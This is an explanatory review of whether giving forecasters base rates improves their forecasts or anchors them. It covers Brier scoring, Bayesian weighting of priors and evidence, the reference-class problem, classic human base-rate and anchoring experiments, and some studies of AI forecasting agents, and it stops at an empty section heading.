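# Does Giving Forecasters Base Rates Improve Their Forecasts or Anchor Them? Evidence from People and AI Systems

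## What a base rate is worth, and how anchoring would show

A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which some event happened. If 30 of the last 100 start-ups of a certain kind failed within two years, the base rate of failure for the next one is 30%. The past cases a forecaster counts as similar make up the *reference class*. *Case-specific evidence* is whatever sets the new case apart from that class, such as an unusually rich founder. Common advice to forecasters is to start from the base rate and then adjust for the case-specific evidence.

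A forecaster who is given a base rate can make two opposite errors. The forecaster may give it less weight than probability theory requires, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. Or the forecaster may stick to it and miss what is special about the case. That would be a form of *anchoring*, which means being pulled toward a number more than the information in it justifies.

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how his own team neglected a base rate. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how much longer they needed, and most guessed about two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert on the team, how similar teams had fared. Fox thought that about 40% had never finished, and he could not name one that had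 finished in under seven years. He also rated this team as slightly below average. The others debated for a few minutes and carried on. The book took another eight years, and no school ever used it.

Like everyone else, Fox had guessed about two years, although he already knew the history of the other teams. He made the connection only when Kahneman asked. So there are two ways to bring a base rate to a forecaster's attention. For most of the team, the 40% was a *supplied* base rate, a historical frequency that came from someone else. For Fox it was *self-generated*, because Kahneman had asked him a question without giving him a figure. A *crowd forecast*, such as a prediction-market price or the median of many people's estimates, differs from both because it already combines the base rate with whatever the crowd knows about the particular case.

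Kahneman calls judging from the details of one's own case the *inside view*, and judging from the record of similar cases the *outside view*. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and that the inside view "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios". The textbook team was therefore anchored on its own plan. Kahneman recommends a better anchor, the base rate, as a starting point for further adjustment. The quality of the forecast then depends on whether the forecaster adjusts. If the team had already finished nine chapters out of ten, a forecaster who still quoted a 40% chance of failure would have made the opposite mistake of ignoring the details of the case. Kahneman also warns that the near-perfect match between Fox's figures and the eventual eight years was a fluke and is not evidence for the outside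 view. The case for the outside view needs a more general argument, which starts with the arithmetic of scoring.

### The score of a forecaster who knows only the base rate

The usual measure for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not.

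If a share r of the questions resolves Yes and a forecaster answers r to every question without reading any, the squared gap is (1−r)² on the Yes questions and r² on the No questions. The average is r(1−r)² + (1−r)r², which simplifies to r(1−r). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the same result.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes 113 questions from a 2025 tournament for AI forecasters on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Of these, 25 (22%) resolved Yes. Always answering 22% gives a Brier score of 0.221 × 0.779, or 0.172, while always answering 50% gives 0.25 whatever the outcomes. A forecaster who knows only the base rate would therefore have almost a third less error than one who always answers 50%.

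But nobody knew the 22% until the questions had resolved. If a forecaster always answers q and the true share is r, the average score is r(1−r) + (q−r)². A wrong base rate therefore worsens the score by the square of its error, so small errors matter little. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) put the share of Yes among Metaculus's binary questions at roughly 30%, and found 29.1% among 1,499 questions its own system generated. A forecaster who used that 30% for Murphy's 113 questions would have scored 0.178 instead of 0.172.

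The same formula works for a single event. If you believe the chance is p and report q, your expected score is p(1−p) + (q−p)², which is lowest when you report what you believe. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*.

The formula also shows when departing from the base rate improves a forecaster's score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) splits the Brier score into the base score r(1−r), which it calls the score to beat, a penalty equal to the average squared departure from the base rate, and a gain that grows with how well the departures line up with the outcomes. By this formula, raising your forecasts for a group of questions from a base rate of 22% to 42% improves your score if more than 32% of them resolve Yes. In general, the true rate in the group must lie past the midpoint between the base rate and your forecast. If a forecaster's departures run against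 the outcomes, the paper recommends forecasting the historical frequency.

That lazy forecast's Brier score depends heavily on how rare the events are. It is 0.0475 at a base rate of 5% and 0.25 at 50%. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but only matches the base rate on the 50% questions averages about 0.125. Another who only matches the base rate on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions averages about 0.1, and looks better. Skill at forecasting rare events can therefore improve the average Brier score very little, even when that skill would matter a great deal to someone preparing for the event.

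Two further words are needed for the ways in which a forecast can be good. A forecaster has good *calibration* if events given a probability near 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise at every other level. A forecaster has good *resolution* if the forecasts separate the cases that happen from those that do not. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a decomposition from 1973 that turns these words into arithmetic:

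Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for miscalibration. Uncertainty is r(1−r) and depends only on the questions. A forecaster who always answers r has zero reliability and zero resolution, because the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but do not distinguish events that happen from events that don't.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, each asking whether a certain cardinal will become Pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The second is not, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but the second set of forecasts is clearly more useful. Its Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.0085 compared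 with 0.0099, reflecting a gain of 0.0019 from resolution and a loss of 0.0005 from miscalibration.

Calibration alone is therefore a poor test for anchoring, since the most anchored forecaster possible, who always gives the base rate, is perfectly calibrated. Calibration still matters to people who use the forecasts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a forecaster can separate Yes from No well and earn a good Brier score while being overconfident, and that anyone who weighs a probability against costs needs the probability to be right.

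### How far the evidence should move a forecast

Probability theory fixes how a base rate and case-specific evidence combine. The rule is Bayes' theorem, and it is easiest to read on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). On that scale 50% is zero, 10% is about −2.2 and 90% is about +2.2. The base rate supplies the starting point, or prior, and the result is the posterior:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)

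The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event will not. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally probable either way, so the forecast should stay at the base rate.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) uses a test that flags 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. If 1% of people have the condition, then among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who have it test positive, as do 990 of the 9,900 who don't. The probability that someone who tests positive has the condition is therefore 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%. That probability rises to 50% with a base rate of 10%, and to 79.4% with a base rate of 30%.

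The same test adds 2.2 to the log-odds in all three cases, but it moves the forecast by 7, 40 and 49 percentage points. The number of points a forecaster moves from the base rate is therefore a bad measure of anchoring, because a move of 7 points can be exactly right.

Real forecasters may weigh either part wrongly. In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a way to describe this, which Benjamin, in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, uses to organise decades of experiments. Put a weight b on the base rate and a weight c on the evidence:

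stated log-odds = b × prior log-odds + c × log(likelihood ratio)

(Benjamin's own letter for b is d.) Bayes' theorem is the case b = c = 1. Base-rate neglect is b below 1, and neglect of the case is c below 1. A researcher who varies the base rate and the evidence across many problems can estimate both weights by regression, after adding a constant and an error term. Here is what a forecaster with each set of weights would answer after a positive result on Jhang's test:

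| Weights | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b = 1, c = 1 (Bayes' theorem) | 8.3% | 50% | 79.4% |
| b = ½, c = 1 (neglects the base rate) | 47.5% | 75% | 85.5% |
| b = 1, c = ½ (neglects the case) | 2.9% | 25% | 56.3% |
| b = ½, c = ½ (neglects both) | 23.2% | 50% | 66.3% |

A forecaster can underweight both the base rate and the evidence, as in the bottom row. Benjamin stresses that the absolute size of each weight matters, and that laboratory evidence shows people underweighting both. The weights can't be inferred from a single problem, because someone with b = c = ½ will forecast too high at a base rate of 1%, too low at 30%, and, by coincidence, exactly right at 10%.

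A single answer close to the base rate is not enough to show anchoring. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, notes that moving too little from the prior could mean that a person overweights the prior or underweights the evidence. The 2.9% in the table comes from a weight of b = 1 on the base rate and c = ½ on the evidence, but b ≈ 1.24 and c = 1 would give the same answer. A different base rate would distinguish the two forecasters, since at 10% the first would answer 25% and the second 37%.

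Some designs isolate one weight. A base rate of 50% has log-odds of zero, so b has no effect and any error comes from c. Any error comes from b instead when the evidence is equally likely under either outcome, because c then has no effect. Jhang's design holds the test fixed and fits a line through a forecaster's answers at the three base rates. The slope is b, which should be 1. Jhang interprets the slope together with the intercept, which in Grether's terms reflects c.

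Two forecasters can earn the same Brier score by making opposite errors, so comparing their scores does not show which of them is anchored. Suppose everyone in a population with a 10% base rate takes a test with a 10% error rate, and a forecaster judges each person from the result. Weighing the base rate and the test correctly gives an average score of 0.055. Halving the weight on either one gives 0.067, and ignoring either one gives 0.090. These ties are exact because a 10% base rate carries as much log-odds as a test with 10% errors, but opposite errors can produce equal scores with other numbers too.

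Staying near the base rate is therefore sometimes correct. A forecaster who moves from 10% to 14% has updated correctly if the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but has badly underused the evidence if the ratio is 9. In a test-and-disease problem, the researcher knows the ratio and can tell which is true. Nobody knows the ratio for a question like "Will this government fall before June?", so c can't be calculated directly from the forecast.

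### Testing for anchoring

Researchers get around this by changing something about the number or the evidence and observing the effect on the forecast. Three manipulations are useful, and they measure slightly different things.

One is to keep the number and change where it supposedly came from. Tell some forecasters that 30% is how often such events happened in the past, and tell others that a random-number generator produced it. A random number carries no information, so any pull it exerts is anchoring in the pure sense. A historical frequency does carry information, so some pull is right. Jhang applies this design to quantities instead of probabilities. For each of 50 factual questions, a model sees a figure 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low, framed either as the output of an unrelated random generator or as coming from a reliable reference source. The measure is an anchoring index:

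index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates moved fully in step with them. For example, if the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and 67, and the estimates are 110 and 100, the index is about 0.12.

The index also works for probabilities if log-odds replace logarithms. If one group gets a base rate of 10%, another gets 30%, and both see the same positive test, perfect Bayesians would answer 50% and 79.4%. The gap between their answers in log-odds equals the gap between the two base rates, so the index is 1. The ideal index is 0 for a random number, but 1 for a genuine base rate when the forecaster knew nothing else about it. In the second case, the index is the same as Grether's b. A study that reports only that forecasts followed the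 supplied base rate therefore has not shown anchoring, since competent forecasters would follow it too.

Another manipulation is to supply a base rate that is deliberately wrong. If forecasters are told 30% when the record shows 10%, and then see the positive test, those who trust the figure will answer 79% when the right answer is 50%. On those cases the expected Brier score worsens by almost 0.09. This is a good way to measure how much harm a bad figure does, which anyone who plans to supply base rates should know. It is a weaker test of irrationality, because a forecaster who believes a false figure and has no other source is misled rather than biased. The result counts as anchoring only if the forecaster had good reason to doubt the number, for instance because the true record was available. Conversely, Jhang notes that because both anchors in that experiment are wrong, a model that knows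 the answer may reasonably ignore them, whatever their stated source.

The last option is to supply a correct base rate along with strong evidence against it. Suppose that 1% of ministers in some country leave office in a given month, and one minister announced yesterday that she will step down on Friday. Moving from 1% to 90% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891, and a public resignation is plausibly stronger than that. Even without knowing the exact ratio, we can tell that a forecaster who stays below 10% is neglecting the evidence about this minister. But only extreme cases are this clear, and a forecaster could pass all of them while still underusing evidence with a ratio of 3 or 5, which is the kind most real questions offer. It helps to add cases where the evidence is nearly worthless and the forecast should barely move, because otherwise a forecaster who ignores base rates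 would look ideal.

### Which past cases count

So far the base rate has been a known number, but in practice somebody has to choose which class of cases to count, and each case belongs to many classes. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs with 60-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, and these groups have different death rates. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*: the probability of an event can change with the way one classifies it. Many see it as a particular, even fatal, problem for the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main rival views face versions of it as well, including the subjectivist view that probabilities are degrees of belief. If so, forecasters still face the problem when they treat their forecasts as personal opinions.

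Murphy's data show how much a base rate can depend on the choice of reference class. The benchmark he uses includes 40 questions about whether facts on Wikipedia pages will change, and 9 of them (22.5%) resolved Yes. None of the 20 questions about whether a vaccine for some disease would exist within one to three months resolved Yes, compared with 4 of the 15 (27%) about chess players' rankings and all 5 about whether a swimmer would still hold a world record.

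Counting each question once, a constant forecast of the overall rate, 22.5%, scores 0.174. Using a separate rate for each of the three pages lowers the score to 0.073. Among the chess questions, 4 of 5 about a player keeping a rank resolved Yes, compared with 0 of 10 about a player's rating rising by at least 1%. Using those rates too lowers the score to 0.020. All of these forecasts are historical frequencies, but the crudest one's score is almost nine times the best one's. Rates also vary by question type among Murphy's questions about armed conflict. A quarter of those asking whether violence would rise at all resolved Yes, while none of those asking about a tenfold spike did.

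This is hindsight, and a narrow reference class may have too few cases to give a reliable base rate. Even if five swimming records all survived, the sixth could still be broken. A standard precaution is to add one to the count of Yes cases and two to the total, which turns 5 out of 5 into 6 out of 7, or 86%. Murphy does this when forecasting temperatures at French weather stations. There the reference class is every past day within ten days of the same calendar date, about 270 days per station, so the correction hardly matters. It can matter with 20 cases. Twenty questions from October 2025 about whether a share price would rise had a Yes rate of 20%, and twenty of the same type from two weeks later had a rate of 45%, so either figure would have been a rather unreliable base rate to give a forecaster.

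A supplied base rate always depends on someone's judgment about which cases are similar. A forecaster who moves away from it may be neglecting it or may have thought of a better reference class, and one can't tell which from the size of the move. The outside and inside views are also hard to separate, because case-specific evidence can always be used to narrow the class. In the medical example, one can start from the 10% base rate and treat the positive test as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, or one can take people who tested positive as the reference class, where the base rate is 50%. Both methods give 50%, but a forecaster who starts from 50% and then multiplies the odds by nine for the positive test counts the test twice and ends up at 90%.

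### When the forecaster already knew

That mistake is *double counting*, and one version of it matters for experiments that supply base rates. Suppose a doctor knows that the base rate is 10%, sees the positive test and correctly says 50%. A colleague then remarks that only 10% of such patients have the disease. The doctor should stay at 50%, because that forecast already includes the base rate. If the doctor treats the remark as new information and adds the base rate's log-odds a second time, the forecast drops back to 10%. To an observer this looks just like anchoring, and the forecast has become less accurate even though the base rate was correct.

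A null result is hard to interpret for the same reason. Murphy built a forecasting agent, a language model that searches the web in several steps and updates a written summary of its beliefs as it goes. On questions drawn from statistical sources, the agent also received the base rate for that source and type of question. The base rate helped a simple baseline that used no language model, but it had a negligible effect on the agent. Murphy attributes this to the agent finding better data through search. That is plausible, and the agent would then have been right not to rely on the cruder number. But an agent that simply disregarded base rates would produce the same result.

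Invented cases partly solve this problem. Jhang wrote 24 new scenarios for the base-rate problems, so that the models could not have seen the answers before and had to use the base rate they were given. Real questions offer no such guarantee. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it, and explaining their bets, since May 2023. A language model might have picked up those forecasts from its training data or through a search engine, and the bettors had presumably considered base rates themselves. A forecaster who starts from a market price of 12% and then lowers it because such events rarely happen has probably counted their rarity twice.

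## Laboratory experiments on people

Psychologists have mostly studied base rates with invented cases. The most famous experiment of this kind is in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 people that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, which they believed had been drawn at random from the hundred, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

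Kahneman and Tversky did not need to know how strongly an interest in mathematical puzzles suggests that someone is an engineer, because both groups read the same description. The likelihood ratio therefore cancels when you divide one group's odds by the other's, and the result should equal the ratio of the prior odds, (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44. If the group told there were 30 engineers gives Jack a 50% chance of being one, the group told there were 70 should give him 84%.

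The average answers were 50% and 55%. In the two-weight formula, this corresponds to a weight of about 0.12 on the base rate, whereas Bayes' theorem requires 1. When asked about a man picked at random, with no description, the same people used the base rate correctly, answering 30% and 70%.

Even an uninformative description led subjects to ignore the base rates. Kahneman and Tversky wrote one about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability whose colleagues liked him, that was meant to give no hint of his profession. The subjects agreed that it gave none, but their median estimate of the probability that he was an engineer was 50% in both groups, when it should have been 30% in one and 70% in the other.

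Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge probability by *representativeness*, meaning how closely a case resembles the typical member of a category. They tested this with a description of Tom W., an orderly, unsociable student. A group of 114 psychology graduate students ranked nine fields of study by how likely Tom was to be in each. Their ranking correlated 0.97 with another group's ranking of how similar Tom was to the typical student in each field, and −0.65 with a third group's estimates of how many students each field had. More than 95% thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the third group estimated that humanities and education had three times as many students. They made these predictions even though they expected the type of personality test behind Tom's description to pick the right field only 23% of the time.

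People make the same mistake when there is no stereotype to mislead them. In the taxicab problem, also from Kahneman and Tversky, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Green. Tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Of every 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Green ones Green, but also 17 of the 85 Blue ones. The chance that the cab was Green is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%.

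Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave the problem to 52 people as part of a larger study whose subjects were mostly applicants sitting Hebrew University's entrance exams. The median answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy, and 36% gave exactly that figure. Only about one in ten came near 41%. Researchers had already reversed the order of the information, swapped the colours and changed the percentages, with much the same result. In one earlier study, subjects chose between written arguments about which information mattered. Half chose the argument that only the witness mattered, although the correct argument was on the list.

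### When people do use the base rate

Bar-Hillel first checked whether people can combine two uncertain pieces of information by adding a second witness, who is right 70% of the time and says the cab was Blue. Of 27 people, 14 put the chance that the cab was Green at 55%, halfway between the 80% implied by the first witness's report and the 30% implied by the second's. So people do combine sources that seem equally relevant, but they average them. When both witnesses said Green, 24 of 29 people answered 75%. Averaging is wrong here because two independent witnesses who agree should be more convincing than either one alone. Together, their reports make Green 90% likely before considering the base rate and 62% likely after.

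Bar-Hillel proposed that people rank information by how relevant it seems, then rely on the most relevant item and neglect the rest. The share of Blue cabs in a city seems to have nothing to do with the cab in question. To test the idea, she kept the numbers and changed the story. A pumping station has two motors, one responsible for 85% of past breakdowns and the other for 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time identifies the more reliable motor as the cause. Here the base rate seems to describe the motor itself. The median of 39 estimates of the probability that this motor was to blame was 40%, close to the correct 41%.

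Individual answers varied widely around that median, and the medians for five stories with the same numbers ranged from 38% to 75%. Still, people used the base rate more when they could see a causal reason for it to matter. Changing the witness evidence also affected their answers. When Bar-Hillel replaced the eyewitness with a pedestrian who had heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue ones had, the median fell to 48%.

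People can also rely on the wrong frequency because it seems to be about the case. In another of Bar-Hillel's problems, 80% of adults say they dream and 20% say they don't, and in close to 70% of married couples both partners give the same answer. People were asked how likely it is that a woman's husband doesn't dream if she doesn't. Most people think the 70% means that people tend to marry others like themselves, and the median answer was 70%. But 68% of couples (0.8² + 0.2²) would match even if they formed at random. So knowing her answer doesn't help predict his, and the right figure is the base rate of 20%.

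Two decades of such puzzles had persuaded many psychologists that people routinely ignore base rates. Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, reviewed the literature and argued that it had overstated the fallacy. The review concluded that people almost always use base rates, and that how much they use them depends on the task and on how they picture it. It also found that people rely on base rates more when they have learned them from experience. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, had already rerun the engineers and lawyers problem. When subjects drew the descriptions themselves and could see that the draw was random, their answers were closer to Bayes' theorem than to neglect of base rates.

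The original data are compatible with both views. Kahneman and Tversky's gap between 50% and 55% was statistically significant, so their subjects did use the base rate, but they gave it about an eighth of the weight they should have. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), one of the published replies to Koehler, accepted most of the critique but warned against overstating it, and defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes' theorem as a standard.

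### Too little updating and too much

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues had reached almost the opposite view of human error. In Edwards's best-known example, one bag holds 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and 8 are red. Most people think there is a 70% to 80% chance that it is the mostly red bag. The right answer is 97%. People revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, which Edwards called *conservatism*.

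The same person can show both conservatism and base-rate neglect. Edwards's bags were equally likely at the start, so he was measuring only how much weight people gave the evidence. Bar-Hillel, however, called conservatism a fluke of the bag experiments. A researcher can make people look cautious or rash by changing how strong the evidence is relative to the base rate.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards at random, showed them one card, and asked which deck it came from. If one deck is 55% spades and the other 45%, a spade should raise the probability of the first deck from 50% to 55%. The researchers varied the mix so that the card ranged from nearly uninformative to nearly decisive. People treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong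 as it was, and very strong evidence as about two-thirds as strong. They went from overestimating to underestimating the evidence at the point where a card made one deck about 64% likely.

In the curve Augenblick and colleagues fitted, the average person treats evidence that should lead to 51% as if it led to 52%, 55% as 56.5%, 80% as 76%, and 95% as 88%. Their explanation is that people can usually tell which way evidence points but not how strongly, so they shift their estimate of its strength towards a moderate value. Earlier researchers had missed the overreaction to weak evidence because they hardly ever used any. In the 21 papers on this kind of task that Benjamin surveyed, whenever people saw a single symmetric signal, it was at least 60% reliable.

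The pattern also appears outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot, and compared the answers with estimates from historical games. The fans overreacted to first-quarter shots, which matter little, and underreacted in the fourth quarter, when a basket can decide the game. Prices in sports betting and stock-index options also moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near.

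This explains much of the conflict between Edwards and the evidence of overreaction, but it does not explain the results for Jack and Dick. In a follow-up with base rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, Augenblick and colleagues estimated the weight on the base rate at between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the method, which is far above 0.12. When both decks were identical, so that the card was worthless, 96% of people correctly answered 50%, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's subjects let a worthless sketch of Dick override the base rate. People seem to recognize an uninformative card more easily than an uninformative character sketch. The follow-up also made the base rate hard to miss by showing it as a number of decks.

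*Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) attributes such differences to limits on attention and mental processing. It predicts that people overreact when the environment is complex and the evidence is noisy. Most real forecasting questions fit that description better than experiments with a deck of cards do.

### Counts instead of percentages

Other researchers asked whether the trouble lay in the way the puzzles present the numbers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, rewrote problems using *natural frequencies*, which are counts of people in one group instead of percentages. Here is their best-known problem in both versions, slightly condensed:

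| | Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | A woman aged 40 at routine screening has a 1% chance of breast cancer | 10 of every 1,000 women aged 40 at routine screening have breast cancer |
| With cancer | 80% chance of a positive mammogram | 8 of the 10 get a positive mammogram |
| Without cancer | 9.6% chance of a positive mammogram | 95 of the other 990 get one too |
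| Question | A woman tests positive. How likely is it that she has cancer? | How many of the women who test positive have cancer? |
| Calculation | (0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) | 8 ÷ (8 + 95) |

Both calculations give 7.8%. When the physician David Eddy gave 100 doctors a similar problem stated in percentages, 95 of them answered between 70% and 80%.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 such problems, each in two versions a week apart. They counted an answer as right only if the number was correct and the written working showed a valid method. Students got 16% of answers right with percentages and 46% with counts. In a shorter version, which left out the base rate and gave only the total number of positives and how many of them had cancer, they got 28% right with percentages and 50% with counts.

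The students' working shows that on the full percentage problems, about 30% of answers ignored or nearly ignored the base rate, mostly by repeating the test's 80%. With counts, this fell to 13%. But the most common mistake across all versions was to multiply the base rate by the 80% and stop there, forgetting the healthy women who also test positive. On the mammogram problem this gives 0.8%, about a tenth of the right answer. So people who use a base rate can still give an answer that is far too close to it.

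Counts make the problem easier partly because a reader can ignore the base rate (10 of every 1,000) and still get the right answer. The 8 and the 95 come from the same 1,000 women, so they already reflect how rare the disease is. In effect, women who tested positive become the reference class. This works for mammograms because somebody has counted the positives, but someone forecasting what a government will do has no such count of governments in the same predicament.

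Later studies found smaller gains. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) report in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* that, on average, 24% of people solved the problems with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. The advantage of natural frequencies shrank when both versions came with a diagram or used the shorter form of the problem.

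Weber and colleagues found that many people who got counts turned them back into percentages and then got stuck as before. In a study of 342 college students, *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) found that counts mainly helped those who scored high on numeracy. Drawing the counts as a tree helps further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 6% of answers were correct with percentages in plain text, 42% with counts in plain text and 60% with a tree of counts.

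### A number from a wheel

Besides giving useful numbers too little weight, people can give useless ones too much, which is where research on anchoring began. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel. The subjects then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

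In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the anchoring index from the previous section is about 0.32 on the log-odds scale, where the ideal is 0. For the engineers and lawyers it was about 0.12, where the ideal was 1. By this measure, the wheel moved people almost three times as much as a genuine base rate did. The comparison is not quite fair, because people had Jack's description to weigh against the base rate, while few knew much about the United Nations to weigh against the wheel. Still, it suggests that a number's influence depends more on how much people know about the case than on whether the number is informative.

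Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start at the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. To support this, they gave one group of students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group five seconds to estimate the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, while the correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

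Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 1997 that the comparison itself causes anchoring. In their account, people asked whether the share is above or below 65% think of reasons it might be high, and those reasons are still in mind when they make their estimate. A simpler possibility is that people take the number as a hint from the experimenter, but this is less plausible when they have just watched a wheel produce it.

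If people anchor because they stop adjusting too soon, urging them to keep adjusting should help. But if Strack and Mussweiler are right, a forecaster who hears "5%" will think mainly of reasons why the event won't happen, and will then misread the evidence about the case as well. Both mechanisms may be real. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found in 2001 that people adjust step by step from a number they thought of themselves, such as 1776 when asked when George Washington became president, but found little sign of this when the experimenter supplied the number. So the same base rate might anchor forecasters in different ways depending on whether they thought of it themselves or were given it.

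It is less clear whether informative numbers influence people more than random ones. Random numbers can have a large effect. In a 2006 study by Birte Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a 3 gave an average of five months, compared with eight months for those who rolled a 9. Andreas Glöckner and Englich compared relevant and irrelevant numbers in 2015 and found that relevant ones can have a larger effect. But a larger effect is not necessarily a larger error, because some adjustment toward a relevant number is justified.

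### Who decides what the right answer is

In all these puzzles the author has already chosen the reference class. Koehler objected that few real tasks fit this framework without ambiguity. *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), another reply to Koehler, went further, arguing that the base-rate fallacy depends on an experimenter who labels one item the base rate and another the evidence about the individual. Without those labels, the fallacy may be undefined.

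The 41% answer to the taxicab problem assumes that a Green cab is as likely as a Blue one to be in a hit-and-run at night. The puzzle gives each company's share of the city's cabs, but the relevant figure is its share of the cabs in accidents like this one. If Blue cabs had such accidents at three times the rate of Green cabs, the answer would be 68%. At nearly six times the rate, the popular answer of 80% would be correct. Bar-Hillel's variations make it unlikely that her subjects were reasoning this way, but a detective on a real case would need to consider accident rates.

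Even the share of Blue cabs depends on the reference class. Bar-Hillel points out that the share in the part of town where the accident happened could replace the citywide share if you knew it exactly, but not if you had only a rough estimate.

The kind of question can also change the direction of the error. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked some questions about a hidden state and others about what would happen next. People updated too little when they inferred the state and too much when they revised their forecasts. Almost all the puzzles in this section, including the engineers and the mammograms, require people to infer a hidden state.

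## Experiments with people forecasting real events

For real events, researchers can give base rates to some forecasters and not to others, then compare the two groups' accuracy once the outcomes are known. They usually can't calculate how much weight a base rate deserved, though.

Kelsey Woerner, then an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, ran an experiment with 308 people, summarized in *Two Lessons for Improving Forecasts* (2012) on the political science blog The Monkey Cage. Each week for four weeks, participants made probability forecasts about the Dow Jones share index, the US unemployment rate, President Obama's approval rating and the price of crude oil. Woerner randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received base rates showing how often changes of various sizes had occurred in each variable over the previous year. Another learned how far off its own forecasts had been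 the week before. The third received no extra information.

Both kinds of information significantly improved accuracy. Compared with people who received neither, the average gain was 10% for one kind and 15% for the other, but Woerner does not say in the summary which was which. The participants included 72 people with backgrounds in finance or economics, whom Woerner spread evenly across the groups to see whether expertise affected the Dow forecasts. The summary has no separate result for them, and with 24 experts in each group, a gain of this size would have been hard to detect.

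These four variables suit base rates unusually well. The public has very little evidence about whether the Dow will rise or fall next week, so a forecaster mainly has to judge how large a change to expect, and a year of past changes helps with that. The experiment shows that historical frequencies can help people outside the laboratory, but it probably would not have revealed anchoring even if everyone had copied the frequencies exactly, because participants had little case-specific evidence to neglect. One year is also a short record. The US government publishes the unemployment rate monthly, so a year of data contains only about twelve changes.

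The feedback group improved too, without seeing any frequencies. Some of the gain in both groups may have come from reminding people that their forecasts are often wrong. Testing this would take a fourth group that got a general warning about overconfidence and no numbers.

### Teaching people to find their own base rates

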